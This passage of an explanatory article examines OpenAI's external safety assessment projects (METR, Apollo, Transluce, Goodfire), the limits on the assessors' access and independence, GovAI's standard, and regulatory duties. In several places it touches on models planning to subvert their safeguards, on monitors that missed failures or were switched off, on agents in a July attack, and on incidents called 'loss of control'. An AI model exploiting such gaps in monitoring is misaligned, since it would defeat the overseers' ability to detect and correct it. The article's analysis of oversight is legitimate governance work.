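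| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Several of these projects test safety tools directly. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of the monitors. Apollo will examine four claims, including the claim that people could detect a model's reasoning if it planned to subvert its safeguards. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on that claim, so strong evidence for or against it would be valuable.

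The assessors will see far more than the public does. Apollo, for example, can examine training data, intermediate versions of models and behaviour that monitors flagged. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that this access covers only the models, periods and questions Apollo has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable.

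Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from system logs. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not learn what.

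*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's own conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a company can face its greatest risks from a model before releasing it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings, including those the public can't see.

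### How independent the assessors are

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. She thinks this matters because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. In July, for instance, staff had seen agents using the message board weeks before the attack, but an assessor would have struggled to learn this from a list of the company's tests.

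OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standard yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them over how they shared information in work with outsiders, and Mowshowitz worries that the firings will discourage other employees from speaking openly to the assessors.

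OpenAI has good reason to screen anyone who will handle unreleased models, since a leak could be dangerous. It has less reason to choose whom assessors may interview, because someone cleared to examine training data could presumably be trusted to talk to the engineers who produced it. Commercial ties raise a separate concern. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. The project may still improve OpenAI's tools, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence that those tools are good enough.

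Time is another limit. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. A six-week project allows a more careful study, but only of a narrow question.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a standard for comparison. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate a concern. It also recommends that assessors cover the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first projects cover alignment and some monitoring, but none focuses mainly on security controls. Transluce can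 take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which meets part of the recommendation on escalating concerns.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor might find that a monitor works well in tests but not learn whether staff left it running or acted on its alarms. In July, OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluation.

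If an assessor reports a serious flaw despite these restrictions, the flaw is probably real. A report of no serious flaws would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI helped to choose where the assessor looked.

### What the accord and the law require

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI understands the accord to include independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so companies can't be sued for ignoring it. A promise to have an auditor also doesn't specify how many attacks a classifier may miss or how quickly a monitor must raise an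 alarm.

Some laws are binding but leave similar questions to the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it decides whether it is. It must record its reasons for that decision and the foreseeable conditions in which they would no longer hold. In the biological weapons example, the company would have to record that its case fails if attackers can copy a public jailbreak.

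That requirement could improve a tool more than a general promise of safety would, because reviewers would know what to check next. But OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts, and it only has to reassess the framework once every 12 months, during which models can change a great deal. It does consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

An auditor who checks compliance with such a framework can confirm that a company set a threshold for its classifier and that the classifier met it. If the threshold was a 50% detection rate, the classifier passes even if it misses half of what it should detect. To find out whether it protects anyone, the auditor would need to question the threshold and test the classifier with her own attacks.

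Courts may also judge these decisions, but only after the fact. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury might have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, with no agreed technical standard to compare them with.
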